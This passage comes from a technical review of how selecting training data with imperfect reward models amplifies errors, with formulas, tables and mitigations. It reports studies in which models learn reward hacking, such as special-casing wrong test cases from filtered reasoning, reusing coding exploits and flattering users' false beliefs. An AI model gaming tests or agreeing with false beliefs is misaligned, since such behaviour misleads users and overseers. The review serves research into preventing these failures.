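Whether training makes a mistake more or less likely also depends on which problems the model already tends to make it on. In one control, the base model gave the same wrong answer with nearly equal probability on every problem. Training made that answer less likely even when the checker accepted it on half of the problems. Roughly, training on other problems makes a wrong answer more likely when the fraction of its occurrences that the checker accepts is higher than the model's overall pass rate. Since the pass rate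 rises during training, the same error can become more common early and less common later.

The number of checker errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they will do. Li and colleagues started from a model with both kinds of error and compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's own pass rate stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching that rate would not have noticed a problem.

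The first update on all accepted samples follows the policy gradient, so it has the same effects across prompts as reinforcement learning. Further training on the same fixed dataset moves the policy towards the base policy restricted to accepted answers. If the base policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and an accepted wrong one 5% of the time, the fully trained policy gives them 89% and 11% of the time. The wrong answer becomes more than twice as common, but still makes up one in nine accepted answers. One thorough round should therefore roughly preserve an error's share of the accepted answers. Many short rounds with fresh samples should behave more like the reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues studied, though they did not test either case.

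Their network had about 100,000 parameters, and they planted the errors in its training data. In a language model, a shared error is more likely to be the same kind of mistake than an identical string. Models seem to vary in whether they treat different exploits as one pattern. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes supervised training on a set of exploits for coding problems. After this training, GPT-OSS models used held-out exploits significantly more often, but Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

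### How selection spreads a trait

A trait can spread without any error in the scores. If correct answers tend to be longer, selecting correct answers makes the policy's answers longer, even if the reward model ignores length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give exact formulas for the size of this effect. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be its proxy score. The share of responses with the trait changes by

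$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{s/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} \;\text{ under softmax weighting, and}\quad n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, u^{n-1}\big) \;\text{ under best-of-n},$$

where both covariances are over the base policy's responses. The proof is short. Each scheme multiplies the probability of a response by a weight $w$ that averages 1, so the change is $\mathbb{E}[gw] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, which is the covariance of $g$ and $w$.

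Suppose 30% of a base policy's responses flatter the user, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups but average 0.5 higher for flattering responses. Softmax weighting at temperature $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The weighted share of flattering responses rises to 41% at temperature 1, 54% at 0.5 and 76% at 0.25.

As n grows, the share of flattering responses selected by best-of-n approaches their share among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose flattery rises steadily from 10% of responses at the lowest scores to 50% at the highest, and the base policy flatters 30% of the time. Best-of-n then selects a flattering response 42% of the time for n = 4, 47.6% for n = 16 and 49.4% for n = 64. Most of the increase has happened by n = 4, so small pools offer little protection against a trait that is common among high-scoring responses.

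The average score gap predicts the direction of change only when selection is weak. Strong selection depends on the top scores, so a few very highly rated flattering responses can reverse that direction. Weak selection changes a trait little if the base policy almost always or almost never shows it, because responses then vary little in that trait.

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They added a hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The team had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so these responses may differ from what it would write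 without that instruction.

A further experiment used best-of-n to choose answers, without training on the winners. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher than correction and fell on the others, so the overall effect of selection depends on the mix of prompts. Correction had scored higher on most prompts, yet a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from.

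Sycophancy is the same error across prompts, even when the false beliefs differ, because a model can apply the rule "agree with the user" to any of them. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to human comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model reproduces the average bias in those comparisons if it can fit them exactly. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. If so, collecting more comparisons from the same people would reduce the accidental errors but not the shared one.

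### Filtered data can still teach hacking

Removing every bad sample may not stop a model from learning bad behavior, because a filter checks for one property and the remaining samples can carry others. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a model learned to cheat from examples that contained no cheating.

The task was to write short programs, with test cases shown in the prompt. One test was always wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case, which the team counted as a hack. They first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten samples per problem to find honest solutions, filtered out hacks with a language model, and then inspected the results by hand, catching two or three hacks the language model had missed. The final dataset had 146 honest solutions,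 each with the reasoning that led to it.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this dataset without the instruction to special-case. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in place reduced hacking.

The reasoning in the solutions probably explains this result. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning for half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a workaround before writing correct code. The filter removed hacks from the final programs but left in the reasoning about tests and workarounds. The covariance formulas describe change relative to the policy that generated the data, which here was a model instructed to cheat. Selection can make the samples better than that policy's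 average but still worse, in some respects, than what the model being trained would already produce.

The team also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, dropping the instruction produced more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on hidden statistical quirks that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text, although such quirks may have strengthened it in that model.

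The evidence is limited to one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, with a small dataset and a deliberate mismatch between the generation and training prompts. The team thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack. They did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of their explanation. They also report that training on honest data without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the instruction. This comparison makes the effect look larger, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack mainly when told to.

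*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, provides some independent support for the idea that text discussing hacking can affect how much a model hacks. In its preliminary experiments, training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower hacking. For developers who generate data under a special prompt and then drop the prompt, the practical lesson is to check the reasoning as well as the answers, and to compare the selected data with what the model would write under its normal prompt.

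### What repeated rounds do

Developers often select, train and then sample again from the improved policy. If the scores stay fixed and the policy imitates the winners perfectly, the result is easy to derive. After one round of best-of-m, a response falls below the original score quantile $u$ with probability $u^m$. The best of n new responses falls below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability

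$$(u^m)^n = u^{mn}.$$

A round of best-of-$n$ followed by a round of best-of-$m$ gives the same distribution as the best of $nm$ samples from the original policy, so five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024. Softmax rounds compound more slowly, since $k$ rounds divide the temperature by $k$. In the flattery example, five softmax rounds at temperature 1 raise the share from 30% to 84%.

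The table applies the best-of-n rule to the earlier example of a rare fault, in which 1% of the base policy's responses are bad but outscore all the others.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n in one round | KL divergence from the original policy, in nats | Responses with the fault | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.40 |
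| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 92% | −0.77 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

Limiting n in each round does not limit the total amount of selection over many rounds, so a developer who never draws more than four samples at a time could see two rounds of improvement and then a collapse.

Real training departs from this calculation, partly because five rounds of best-of-4 draw only 20 samples per prompt, which cannot match a search through 1,024. If the base policy gives an excellent answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, the first four samples will include it only 0.4% of the time. The equivalence assumes that the policy learns the right probability for that answer anyway. A fault that affects 1% of responses on every topic is much easier to learn, because it is selected on about 390 of 10,000 prompts in the first round. Repetition should therefore amplify shared traits, including shared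 errors, more reliably than it finds rare good answers to particular prompts.

Incomplete imitation slows the process. Suppose that each round produces an equal mixture of the previous policy and its best-of-4 distribution. If responses with a very rare trait always score highest, the trait becomes about 2.5 times as common per round instead of four times. Over five rounds it becomes about 98 times as common, compared with 1,024 times under perfect imitation. Repeated selection can also help when the scores are reliable, as it did in Chaudhry's counting puzzles.

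#### Mixing in original data

Developers can add samples from the original policy, or the human data behind it, to every round. In the rare-fault example, if half of each round's data is original, the fault still spreads to 28% of responses after five rounds and settles at about 46%. If 80% is original, it settles at 3.3%. Best-of-4 makes a rare winning trait up to four times as common, so the trait grows faster than the original data dilute it when selected data make up more than a quarter of the mixture.

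Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general result with the same threshold. They study repeated training on soft best-of-n, with $K$ samples per selection. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected to original data. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then after any number of rounds

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) \leq -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

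With $K = 4$ and 80% original data, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats. The average exponentiated score also provably stays above its starting level, so dilution does not erase the benefit. The condition is harder to meet for larger pools, since $K = 16$ requires more than 15 original examples for every selected one. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but a policy trained with less original data may also remain stable, particularly if the scores do not vary much.

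#### Changing the reward model between rounds

If each softmax round uses a different reward model, the scores in the exponents add up:

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0 \exp\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k}{\beta}\right).$$

Running $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$, each with a different reward model, is the same as running one round at temperature $\beta/k$ with the average of the $k$ scores. Independent errors partly cancel in that average, and with four reward models their standard deviation falls by half. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share, and the lower temperature makes its effect in the exponent four times as large.

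Retraining the reward model thus protects the policy over repeated rounds only to the extent that the reward model's mistakes change. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. Keeping the old reward model carries a different risk, because each round of training can change the format of the policy's reasoning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models become less accurate when that format or the difficulty of the questions changes.

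### Loss of diversity and training on curated output

Selection narrows a policy even when the highest-scoring responses are good. Suppose a model answers a question in two equally good styles, each half the time, and the reward model always scores the first style 0.01 higher. With best-of-4, the second style is selected only if all four samples have it, so its share falls to 6% after one round and 0.0015% after two. Softmax weighting at temperature 1 barely changes the shares, leaving the second style at 49.5% after two rounds. Best-of-n ignores the size of the gap, so repeating it nearly eliminates the second style over a meaningless difference in score.

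Softmax selection also removes diversity in the end. Ferbach and colleagues were interested in image generators that offer users four pictures and let them pick one to enlarge. The chosen pictures enter public datasets, and later models train on them. If a model trains only on such choices and imitates them perfectly, each round changes the average exponentiated score by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e^{s}\big)}{e^{s_{\max}}},$$

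where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score the original model can reach. The average keeps rising as long as scores vary. Since it cannot rise above $e^{s_{\max}}$, the variation must eventually disappear. If the original model gives the top score with positive probability, the policy converges to its top-scoring outputs in their original proportions. Outputs with exactly equal top scores therefore survive together, but a learned reward model rarely produces exact ties.

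They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. That score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the model's output became steadily more uneven across classes.

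Ferbach and colleagues then mixed in two real photographs for every selected picture. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average score rose before levelling off. Three repetitions gave similar curves. However, the models were small, and the experiments used a classifier in place of human choices.

Two later papers relax the assumption that selection follows one honest and unchanging set of preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some of the data is selected maliciously, to push a model away from what its users want. In tests on CIFAR-10, adding real data moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers people whose tastes shift in response to what the model produces. Preferences can then drift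 with the model while diversity collapses, and the problem would not be visible from the scores alone, because they follow the changing tastes. The paper proposes choosing both the amount and the content of the reference data to steer the model towards a desired balance, and tests this on images and on news text from GPT-2.

Large developers have met the same narrowing in practice, and Tencent's team trained a fresh copy of its model on the selected outputs because of it. With limited training, the fresh copy keeps more of the original model's range. If it imitated the selected data perfectly, starting fresh would make no difference, because the data alone would determine the result. In either case, the selected examples still carry whatever traits the earlier policy had come to favour.

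## Limiting how hard the data are selected

Developers can rely less on a flawed reward model by drawing fewer samples, raising the temperature, choosing at random among several high scorers, or penalising responses that the base policy would rarely write. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on answers or actions chosen at run time. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) also trained models on the responses they selected.

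### Fewer samples, or a choice among several high scorers

In the earlier example, where 1% of responses are bad but the reward model scores them above all the others, the true reward of best-of-n peaks near n = 16 and then falls. Capping n at 16 avoids most of the harm, but it also limits the gain if the reward model has no such fault.

The right n depends on the reward model. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With a reward model trained on little data, they saw it get worse beyond 32. Both results concern answers chosen at run time. In training, Xiao's DPO models also did worse with very large pools, but probably because of the low-scoring rejected answers.

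A developer can instead draw a large pool and pick at random among its top few responses. The table applies this to the rare-fault example.

| Rule | True reward without the fault | True reward with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Best of 64 | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| Random choice from the top four of 64 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Best-of-64 selects a bad response 47% of the time. Choosing at random from the four highest-scoring responses selects a bad one only 16% of the time, because bad responses seldom take all four places. When the scores don't overrate bad responses, the random choice lowers true reward by 0.31 compared with best-of-64.

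Softmax weights give similar protection only if the top scores are close together. In a pool of 64, a bad response that outscores every other by five times the temperature gets at least 70% of the weight.

Choosing at random from the few highest-scoring responses, rather than always taking the top one, does little to reduce an error that most high-scoring responses share. In the earlier example where flattery is more common at higher scores, best-of-64 selects a flattering response 49.4% of the time, and a random choice from the top four does so 48.5% of the time.

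### Regret bounds for soft best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues compare soft best-of-n with best-of-n by bounding the regret, here the gap in expected true reward between the best possible policy and the selected responses. They assume that the true reward and the proxy score are each uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 under the base policy, and that each reaches its maximum for some response. This amounts to converting rewards to quantiles, so only errors in ranking matter.

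Let $C_r$ be 1 divided by the probability that the base policy gives a response with the highest true reward, and let $C_s$ be the same for the proxy score. Both are large when coverage is poor. With $\beta$ as the temperature, their bound is

$$\text{regret} \leq \sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{C_s} + \sqrt{C_r}\big) + \sqrt{2\log\Big(1 + \frac{C_s - 1}{n}\Big)} + \beta \log C_r,$$

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-s)^2/\beta}\big].$$

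The first term accounts for scoring errors. At high temperatures $\varepsilon_\beta$ is close to the mean squared error, and as the temperature falls to zero it rises to the largest squared error on any response. The second term accounts for having only n samples. The third accounts for selecting softly, and it disappears for best-of-n.

Suppose that 1% of responses score 0.9 too high and the errors on the rest are negligible. Then $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}$ is 0.9 for best-of-n and 0.11 at temperature 1. If $C_r$ and $C_s$ are both 100 and n is very large, the bound is 18 for best-of-n and 6.8 for soft selection. Both bounds are uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, and a lower upper bound would not prove that soft selection does better anyway. The analysis shows why softness can help when a few responses are badly misjudged, but developers cannot use it to choose a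 temperature.

If the scores are exactly right, the first term is zero and best-of-n has the smaller upper bound on regret. With exact scores and many samples, softmax weighting at temperature 0.1 gives an average true reward of about 0.90, while best-of-n approaches 1. Best-of-n still has some regret in a finite pool. Aminian and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret, assuming a gap between the highest true reward and the next highest. With exact scores and $C_r = 100$, the regret of best-of-64 is at least 53% of that gap, because 53% of pools contain no response with the highest true reward.

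One test applied soft best-of-n at run time to a 1-billion-parameter model, using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and a language model as the final judge. With a weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large n under best-of-n, and soft selection reduced the fall, but all the scores were between about 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, selection raised the scores from about 0.5 to over 0.8, so improving the reward model helped much more than softening the selection.

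### Tuning the strength with HedgeTune

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the selection strength with the highest true reward. It needs responses with both a proxy score and a true reward. The developer collects the true rewards once, from people, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use.

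HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles and looks at how the true reward $Q(u)$ varies with the quantile $u$. For best-of-n, it then solves for the n at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-n with a fixed pool size, the method searches for the temperature at which the true reward and the score quantile have zero covariance among the selected responses. At that temperature, selected responses with higher scores no longer tend to have higher true rewards.

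The method relies on a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose a response is correct if its score quantile lies between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a correct response 49% of the time at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if $Q$ has at most one turning point, so a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting a solution of the equation.

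Labels near the top of the score range matter most. Whether to go beyond 64 samples depends largely on responses around the 98.5th percentile, but 1,000 randomly chosen responses include only about 15 above it.

Khalaf and colleagues had far more labels than that in their tests, and in all of them they selected answers at run time. In the first test, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

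In the second, they trained small proxy reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell as selection got harder, tuning n or the temperature kept it at its peak. It was best not to select when the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout.

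### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which varies the size of the pool. For each prompt, it draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and keeps the best of that many samples. Averaging the best-of-n density $n u^{n-1}$ over these pool sizes gives

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

This is close to an exponential in $u$, which is the form of the policy with the highest expected quantile for a given KL divergence. At the same expected quantile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal policy.

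The improvement is small in practice because ordinary best-of-n already comes within one percentage point of the best possible win rate. With Best-of-Poisson, a developer can set the average pool size to any number above one, including fractions, without also choosing a temperature. But the method still picks the highest score in every pool, and in the experiments the true reward rose and fell much as it did with best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson could select training data by drawing a different number of samples for each prompt, but Khalaf and colleagues tested it only for selecting answers.

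### Adapting to each prompt with Best-of-Tails

A single setting may be too sharp for some prompts and too soft for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose the weighting separately for each prompt from the shape of its highest scores. With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, a response with score $s$ gets the weight

$$\Big[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{s}{\beta}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

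As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the softmax weight $e^{s/\beta}$, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear in the score. At temperature $\beta = 0.1$, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under softmax weighting, but only 1.8 times under linear weighting.

To set $\alpha$, the method takes the top $K$ of n scores, with $K$ about $\sqrt{n}$, and computes

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - s_{(K+1)}}{1 - s_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0},$$

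where $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. A large $\hat\kappa$ means that many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, which differs from the usual sense of rare but extreme values. They argue from a regret bound that high scores which are rare need sharp weights to pick them out. When many responses score near the top, sharp weights can gain little and the risk from wrong scores matters more.

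Best-of-Tails was tested at run time on maths, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with up to 1,024 samples. The true reward under best-of-n and softmax selection typically rose and then fell. Linear weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the fall and reached higher true rewards than linear weighting.

However, Gui, Shao and colleagues found that the shape of the score distribution does not show whether the highest-scoring responses are good. In most of their experiments, Hsu and colleagues also set $\kappa_0$ to the median of $\hat\kappa$ across prompts, so half the prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5 and half get one below, regardless of how reliable the reward model is.

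The estimate is noisy below about 50 samples, and with 16 samples it is calculated from four scores and a cut-off. This noise limits its use for training data, where pools are often smaller. Hsu and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate Best-of-Tails but leave it to future work.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Softmax weighting already has a KL penalty built in. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply an earlier theorem showing that the ideal softmax policy has the best worst-case reward over a set of possible scoring errors. The set contains every error $e(y)$ that satisfies

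$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{e(y)/\beta}\big] \leq 1.$$

Under this condition, a response with a probability of 1% may be overrated by up to 4.6 times the temperature, but one with a probability of 30% by only 1.2 times. The guarantee therefore allows larger errors on rarer responses. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether the errors of real reward models satisfy the condition.

A KL penalty works badly as a rule for picking a single response. A policy that always gives response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ from the base policy, and this value depends heavily on the response's length and exact wording. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues found values from 627 to 5,870 among 128 responses. Ichihara and colleagues tuned the penalty for 15 combinations of reward model and dataset. The best strength was always the weakest they tried, and selecting with the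 penalty never beat plain best-of-n.

Their randomised version did worse than even random sampling in ten of the 15 combinations, probably because it counts the base policy's probabilities twice, first by drawing samples from that policy and then by multiplying the softmax weights by the same probabilities. This strongly favours the most probable response, which is often short. The result is not evidence against ordinary soft best-of-n, which uses only the softmax weights.

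Jinnai and colleagues measure distance by meaning instead. Their regularised best-of-n picks the response with the largest value of

$$s(x, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two responses according to a language model's numerical representation of their text, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A response unlike the other samples needs a higher score to win. Ichihara and colleagues also tried subtracting $\lambda$ divided by the response's length, which favours longer responses.

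The table shows how often each rule beat plain best-of-n on prompts that test harmlessness, with answers selected at run time. Eurus-RM-7B, another reward model, stood in for the true reward. The second column gives the rank correlation between its scores and the proxy's.

| Proxy reward model | Correlation | Random sampling | Similarity term | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
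| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 49.9% | 51.6% |

The similarity term helped most where the scores were almost uninformative and random sampling did about as well as best-of-n. It made no difference with the most accurate proxy. Ichihara and colleagues warn that cautious selection can lower performance when the proxy is good. The judge, Eurus-RM-7B, is also fallible, and preferred polished but wrong programs in tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues.

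Jinnai and colleagues then used the similarity term to build training data. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained the model with DPO on pairs of these responses. They compared two datasets, one with the plain best-of-128 response as the winner in each pair and one with the regularised best-of-128 response, and used the lowest-scoring response as the loser in both. Averaged over three runs, the models trained on regularised winners had higher Eurus scores than those trained on plain winners.

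About ten prompts with trusted scores were also enough to choose a good $\lambda$ for run-time selection. The training result comes from one proxy reward model and only from DPO, so it does not show whether the same winning responses would improve supervised fine-tuning.

### Softer selection for a simulated robot

The most detailed test of softer selection with a known fault in the scorer comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 task cases in which a robot must handle objects without gripping them wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator predicted the next five steps of each movement and scored it, giving safety and progress equal weight. The team selected actions at run time and never trained the policy on them.

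They put one of three errors into the scoring simulator and left the robot's actual surroundings unchanged. The simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, it responded too weakly, or the predicted object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With best-of-75 selection and an accurate simulator, it completed 49.8% safely and broke a safety rule in 4.5%.

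Averaged over the three errors, best-of-75 still improved safe completion to 47.0%, but results on some groups of tasks got worse as the number of candidates increased. When the arm was over-responsive, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The team chose these tasks after seeing the results, but the decline also appeared when they increased the attempts per task from 10 to 18.

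They then kept 75 candidates and tried soft best-of-n at four temperatures. The table shows the temperature they highlighted for each error, as a fraction of the typical spread of scores among the candidates.

| Simulator error | Temperature | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too responsive | 1/8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
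| Arm not responsive enough | 1/16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 1/2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

No single temperature was best on both measures under every error, and the softest setting lost most of the gain. The improvements are also uncertain, because with 600 attempts per setting, a gain of 4.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent.

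Soft selection with a faulty arm model also completed slightly more attempts safely than best-of-75 with the accurate simulator, although it broke safety rules more often. The higher completion rate may be due to chance, or soft selection may help because the score covers only the next five steps. Testing soft selection with the accurate simulator would separate that benefit from protection against simulator errors.

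The team also tried changing the balance between safety and progress. They replayed saved candidates in the accurate simulator and fitted the two weights that would have selected the best actions. For the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on 90 decisions from three tasks and tested them on the other 57. For noisy positions, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 decisions.

Compared with soft selection using the original weights, soft selection using the fitted weights had slightly higher safe completion with the over-responsive arm, 53.9% against 52.3%. On the hardest tasks near people, safe completion rose from 34 to 43 of 50 attempts. With the under-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The fitted weights also made selection three to four times softer for this arm, so the new balance of weights may not be the only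 cause.

With noisy positions, the fit gave safety zero weight. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

The most worrying errors were unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. Khattar and colleagues reanalysed saved decisions from 40 of the task cases with noisy positions, using a selection rule that discards every movement predicted to be unsafe. As the number of candidates increased from five to 75, the number of decisions at which this rule still chose an unsafe movement rose from 95 to 161. No filter based on the simulator's own predictions could have caught these errors. Softer selection may choose such movements less often, but it does not distinguish them from safe ones. Smaller pools, higher temperatures and penalties for leaving the base policy also reduce exposure to wrong scores without identifying them.

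## Making the scores more cautious or more accurate

Developers can also correct the scores before selecting responses. Halving every score, as in the earlier example with normal errors, doesn't change which response scores highest. A correction can change what best-of-n selects only if it treats some responses differently from others.

### Corrections that change the winner

Shrinking scores towards their average can change the ranking if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. Response A scores 2.5, but it is unlike the reward model's training data, and its score has an error variance $\tau^2$ of 4. Response B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1. Multiplying each score by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ gives 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B now ranks above A.

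Pessimism instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Subtracting one standard deviation of error also gives 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. But shrinkage raises an unreliable low score, while pessimism lowers it further. If a developer uses pessimistic scores to choose the loser of each preference pair, many losers will be unfamiliar responses, and DPO will push the policy away from them whether or not they are bad. To be cautious about losers, the developer would have to add the penalty to the scores rather than subtract it.

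Selecting with one reward model and evaluating the winner with another removes the bias from the reported score if the two models' errors are independent. In the normal example, the best of 16 has an average score of 2.50 from the model that selected it and 1.25 from the second model, which matches its true reward. The choice is no better, because the second model wasn't used to make it. If the developer selects by the average of the two models' scores, the winner's true reward rises to 1.44, but its score is biased again, at 2.16. Getting both the better choice and an unbiased score requires a third model to evaluate the winner. If the developer selects with only one model and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when both were trained on the same comparisons, the second model's estimate is about 1.87 and half the bias remains.

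### Coverage and the limits of selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good a response any selection rule can find at inference time with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error on ordinary samples from the base policy:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(s(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big].$$

They compare the selected responses with those of some better policy, $\pi_{\text{good}}$, and measure coverage by

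$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{good}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A larger C means poorer coverage. For example, C is 100 if the better policy samples only from the best 1% of the base policy's responses, in their original proportions.

They prove that for any selection rule and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case with coverage no worse than C in which the average true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

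$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It arises because a small average error over ordinary samples can include large errors on rare ones. An error of 1 on 1% of responses gives the same $\varepsilon$ as an error of 0.1 on all of them. If the responses one hopes to find are in that 1%, the scores are useless for identifying them, and drawing more samples does not help.

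For best-of-n, they prove an upper bound on the shortfall. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

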